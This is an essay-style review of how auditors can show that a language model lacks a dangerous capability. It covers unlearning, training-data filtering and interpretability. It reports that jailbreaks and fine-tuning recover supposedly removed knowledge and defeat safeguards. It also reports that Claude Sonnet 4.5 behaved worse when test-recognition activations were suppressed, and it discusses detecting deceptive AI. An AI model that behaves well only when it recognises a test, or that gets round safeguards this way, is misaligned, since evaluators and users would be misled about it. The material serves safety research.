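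Pretraining loss comes closer to measuring what a model has learned. It measures how well the model predicts text after the main stage of training, before developers use reinforcement learning to improve its performance on tasks. It therefore doesn't reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

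*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an even clearer counterexample. It compares several models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training each model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. One model's training data included texts on dangerous biology, while software had removed such texts from the data for others. The models therefore differed in the knowledge an auditor would care about, although their size and compute were the same.

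Low training compute is some evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If no model trained with fewer than 10²⁰ operations has had a capability, another such model probably lacks it too. This is a generalisation from past models, and a new training method could make it false. The auditor also has to get the compute figure from the developer, because a weights file shows the number of weights but not how long the model was trained.

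### Knowledge that remains after unlearning

To check whether unlearning has removed dangerous knowledge, developers usually ask the model questions about the topic. If it no longer answers correctly, they may conclude that the knowledge is gone.

In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this conclusion by examining the weights. Some of the vectors that MLP units add to the residual stream promote the vocabulary of one subject, and Hong and colleagues call these concept vectors. One concept vector in Llama 2 7B, for instance, gives high scores to "Harry", "Hog", "Herm", "wand" and "magic".

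Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, the two models in the study, each have 352,256 MLP vectors in all. To find the concept vectors, Hong and colleagues:

1. scored every vector against the vocabulary and discarded 30% of those in each layer, based on their average score;
2. had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of each remaining vector expressed a single concept;
3. read through the highest-rated vectors themselves and kept 375 that stood for something specific, such as Netflix or the Olympic Games;
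4. added random noise to each of these vectors in turn, and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed substantially while its answers about other concepts stayed similar.

Researchers selected 285 concept vectors and then applied several unlearning methods to the models. The models stopped producing information about the concepts, but the vectors hardly changed. Unlearning had mostly stopped the models from using them. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, made the vectors active again and brought back some of the knowledge. Damaging the vectors directly removed the knowledge much more effectively than these methods did and made jailbreaks less successful.

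In this case, reading the weights revealed knowledge that ordinary questions had missed, but the same method could not have shown that the knowledge was absent. The 285 vectors are about 1 in 2,500 of the candidates in the two models. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed others, and that some concepts may not have a vector of their own. A developer could pass an audit that relied on this test by scrambling the vectors that the search finds, even if the model also stored the same knowledge elsewhere.

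Deeb and Roger designed a test that uses fine-tuning instead. An attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the facts it is supposed to have forgotten, chosen so that nobody could guess the remaining facts from them. If the model then answers questions about the remaining facts correctly, that information must still have been in its weights. When they tested existing unlearning methods, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning.

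Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that unlearning also leaves persistent "fingerprints" in a model's behaviour and internal representations. An auditor who finds them would know to try harder to recover whatever the developer removed. A model without them might never have learned the dangerous material, or might have learned it and never gone through unlearning.

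### How much retraining restores a missing ability

Knowledge should be harder to recover from a model that never acquired it than from one that has only stopped using it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with their filtered models. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every training document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge.

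O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with a public test whose questions are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Scores on this test can mislead, because always choosing the longest of the four options gives 46%, while random guessing gives 25%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

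They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the same 24,453 documents. Two passes took up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, or about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by other methods.

| Safeguard | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods applied after training | Several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer | Safeguard undone |
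| Circuit breaking | Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text | Safeguard quickly undone |
| Filtered training data | Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text | No gain in the missing knowledge |
| Filtered training data | Up to 10,000 steps on dangerous biology | Substantial resistance |
| Filtered training data | A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Model uses the passage |
| Filtered training data and circuit breaking | The same passage in the prompt | Model fails to use it |
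| Any safeguard tested, alone or combined | Fine-tuning and the passage together | Safeguard fails |

Circuit breaking is further training that scrambles a model's activations when a prompt concerns a harmful topic. It is the only safeguard in the table that stopped a model from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little if the information is easy to find, because a person could read it without help. This is less reassuring when the model can explain the information or combine it with other sources.

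The filtered models provide some of the best evidence so far that a body of knowledge can be absent from a language model, not just suppressed. However, the attack used to test this had a small budget. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the model, and took 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. Someone with $100,000 could do a thousand times as much fine-tuning and also look for better data and settings, so the results are a lower limit on what retraining can restore.

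Most of this evidence came from the training data and from running the models. Nobody proved from the filtered models' weights that the knowledge was missing. An outside auditor with only the weights could not tell which documents a developer had removed, so she would need the training records and a way to verify them.

Filtering also works best for knowledge that appears in a recognisable set of documents. It is less clear what a developer should remove to prevent a model from learning to hack, since much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

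### How evaluators assess dangerous capabilities now

Developers decide in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, then run the model to test for those capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, includes among the most realistic tests one that simulates a large part of a threat from start to finish. For biological weapons, evaluators might ask novices to carry out a harmless version of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much access improves the success rate.

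*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a good example of current practice. It describes a test in which OpenAI's models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The abstract of the full paper, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), therefore notes that the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on.

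Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These results are convincing evidence of a dangerous capability, but they don't show that the model could break into any real company, because no security team was defending the network and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

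An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. This is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability than the other models' successes are that they have it. Even 12 failures in 12 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. Other prompts, better tools or fine-tuning might also have raised that rate.

It is also unclear what an auditor could have looked for in the weights. Nobody had planted a route into Zero Energy, so the models had to find one during the test. They presumably combined general skills in programming and security, so an auditor would have had to predict from the weights how well those skills would work together on a network the models had never encountered.

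Companies sometimes respond to this uncertainty by assuming a capability is present. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's announcement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic activated stronger protections as a precaution. OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

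Ruling out a capability through tests is also becoming harder as models improve. Evaluators usually show that a model falls short of some level by giving it a sufficiently hard test, on which it scores poorly. They can't do this once models pass the hardest tests available. The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that companies partly justify releasing their models by citing upper limits on the risk, and argues that suitable tests are running out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), at the evaluation organisation METR, likewise conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

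Researchers sometimes use a model's internals when they assess it for release, but mainly to study how it tends to behave. For example, Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes how researchers identified activation patterns associated with the model recognising a test, then suppressed them while it ran. In some tests the model then behaved worse, which suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising the tests. Outputs alone might not have shown this. But the evidence came from activations in particular runs, and Anthropic still judged the model's biological and cyber capabilities mainly by its performance on tasks.

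### Can interpretability provide the missing evidence?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that reading a model's internals will become a much larger part of safety testing. In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he describes a future check, similar to a brain scan, that would very likely find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

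Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in the 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability methods are unlikely to become reliable enough to show that a dangerous capability is absent. Current tools explain only part of what a network does, and their errors could hide something important, so researchers who find no sign of deception can't tell whether there was none or the tool missed it. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests can be highly reliable either, because a capable model might recognise them and behave well. He recommends using interpretability as one safeguard among several, since different methods may catch different failures.

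Supporters of Amodei's view can reply that the tools are young and improving quickly. Language models can already do much of the slow work of examining components. Even a scan that finds only half of the serious problems that other tests miss is useful, because a developer can fix those problems before release.

The two positions are more compatible than the essays' titles suggest, because Amodei aims to detect most problems, while Nanda mainly objects to relying on interpretability to rule a problem out. Nanda currently has the stronger argument about claims of absence. In the most readable model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied, 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable description, and a dangerous capability could depend on some of those. Planting a flaw, as in Amodei's example, tests detection only for flaws that someone thought to plant.

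*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes a different case for examining weights. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. With white-box access, she can also inspect and change the weights and activations. This lets her calculate which changes to a prompt would have the most effect, fine-tune the model to uncover hidden knowledge, and study its mechanisms. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to receive information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data and internal test results.

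Their argument doesn't depend on anyone reading a capability directly from the weights. Access to the weights makes behavioural testing stronger, because an auditor can try many more of the combinations covered by the definition of absence. O'Brien and colleagues needed this access to attack their models by adding optimised changes to the activations. The attacks were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but did not work on the harder version of the test, so the models may only have become better at guessing from the options.

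The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* raises the same concern about an earlier evaluation by AISI, which seemed to have only shallow access to the model. Evaluators with such access may fail to bring out a capability that users later find, because users have more time and can try techniques developed after the evaluation.

Developers may object that wider access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the weights. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need their own copy. They could work on the developer's premises or through a controlled interface that lets them fine-tune a model and examine its activations without downloading it. These arrangements reduce the risk of theft, but an auditor who uses the interface has to trust that it connects to the model the developer will release.

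Sharkey and colleagues, including Nanda and Casper, list many of the problems that researchers would have to solve before examining a network could support a claim that it lacks a dangerous capability. They define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. They divide the work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing those descriptions.

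All three steps have unsolved problems. Neurons and attention heads are poor units of analysis, and the methods that look for better units lack solid theoretical foundations. A description of the inputs that activate a part may leave out its effects on the rest of the network. Researchers often validate their descriptions on networks whose mechanisms they already know, but success on those doesn't guarantee success on a large model trained in the ordinary way.

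Sharkey and colleagues also list two open problems in prediction, which are predicting how a model will behave in new situations and predicting which capabilities it will gain from further training. Auditors need the second prediction for any model whose weights the public can download, because they have to rule out the capability both in the original model and in every version that someone could make from it within the budget.
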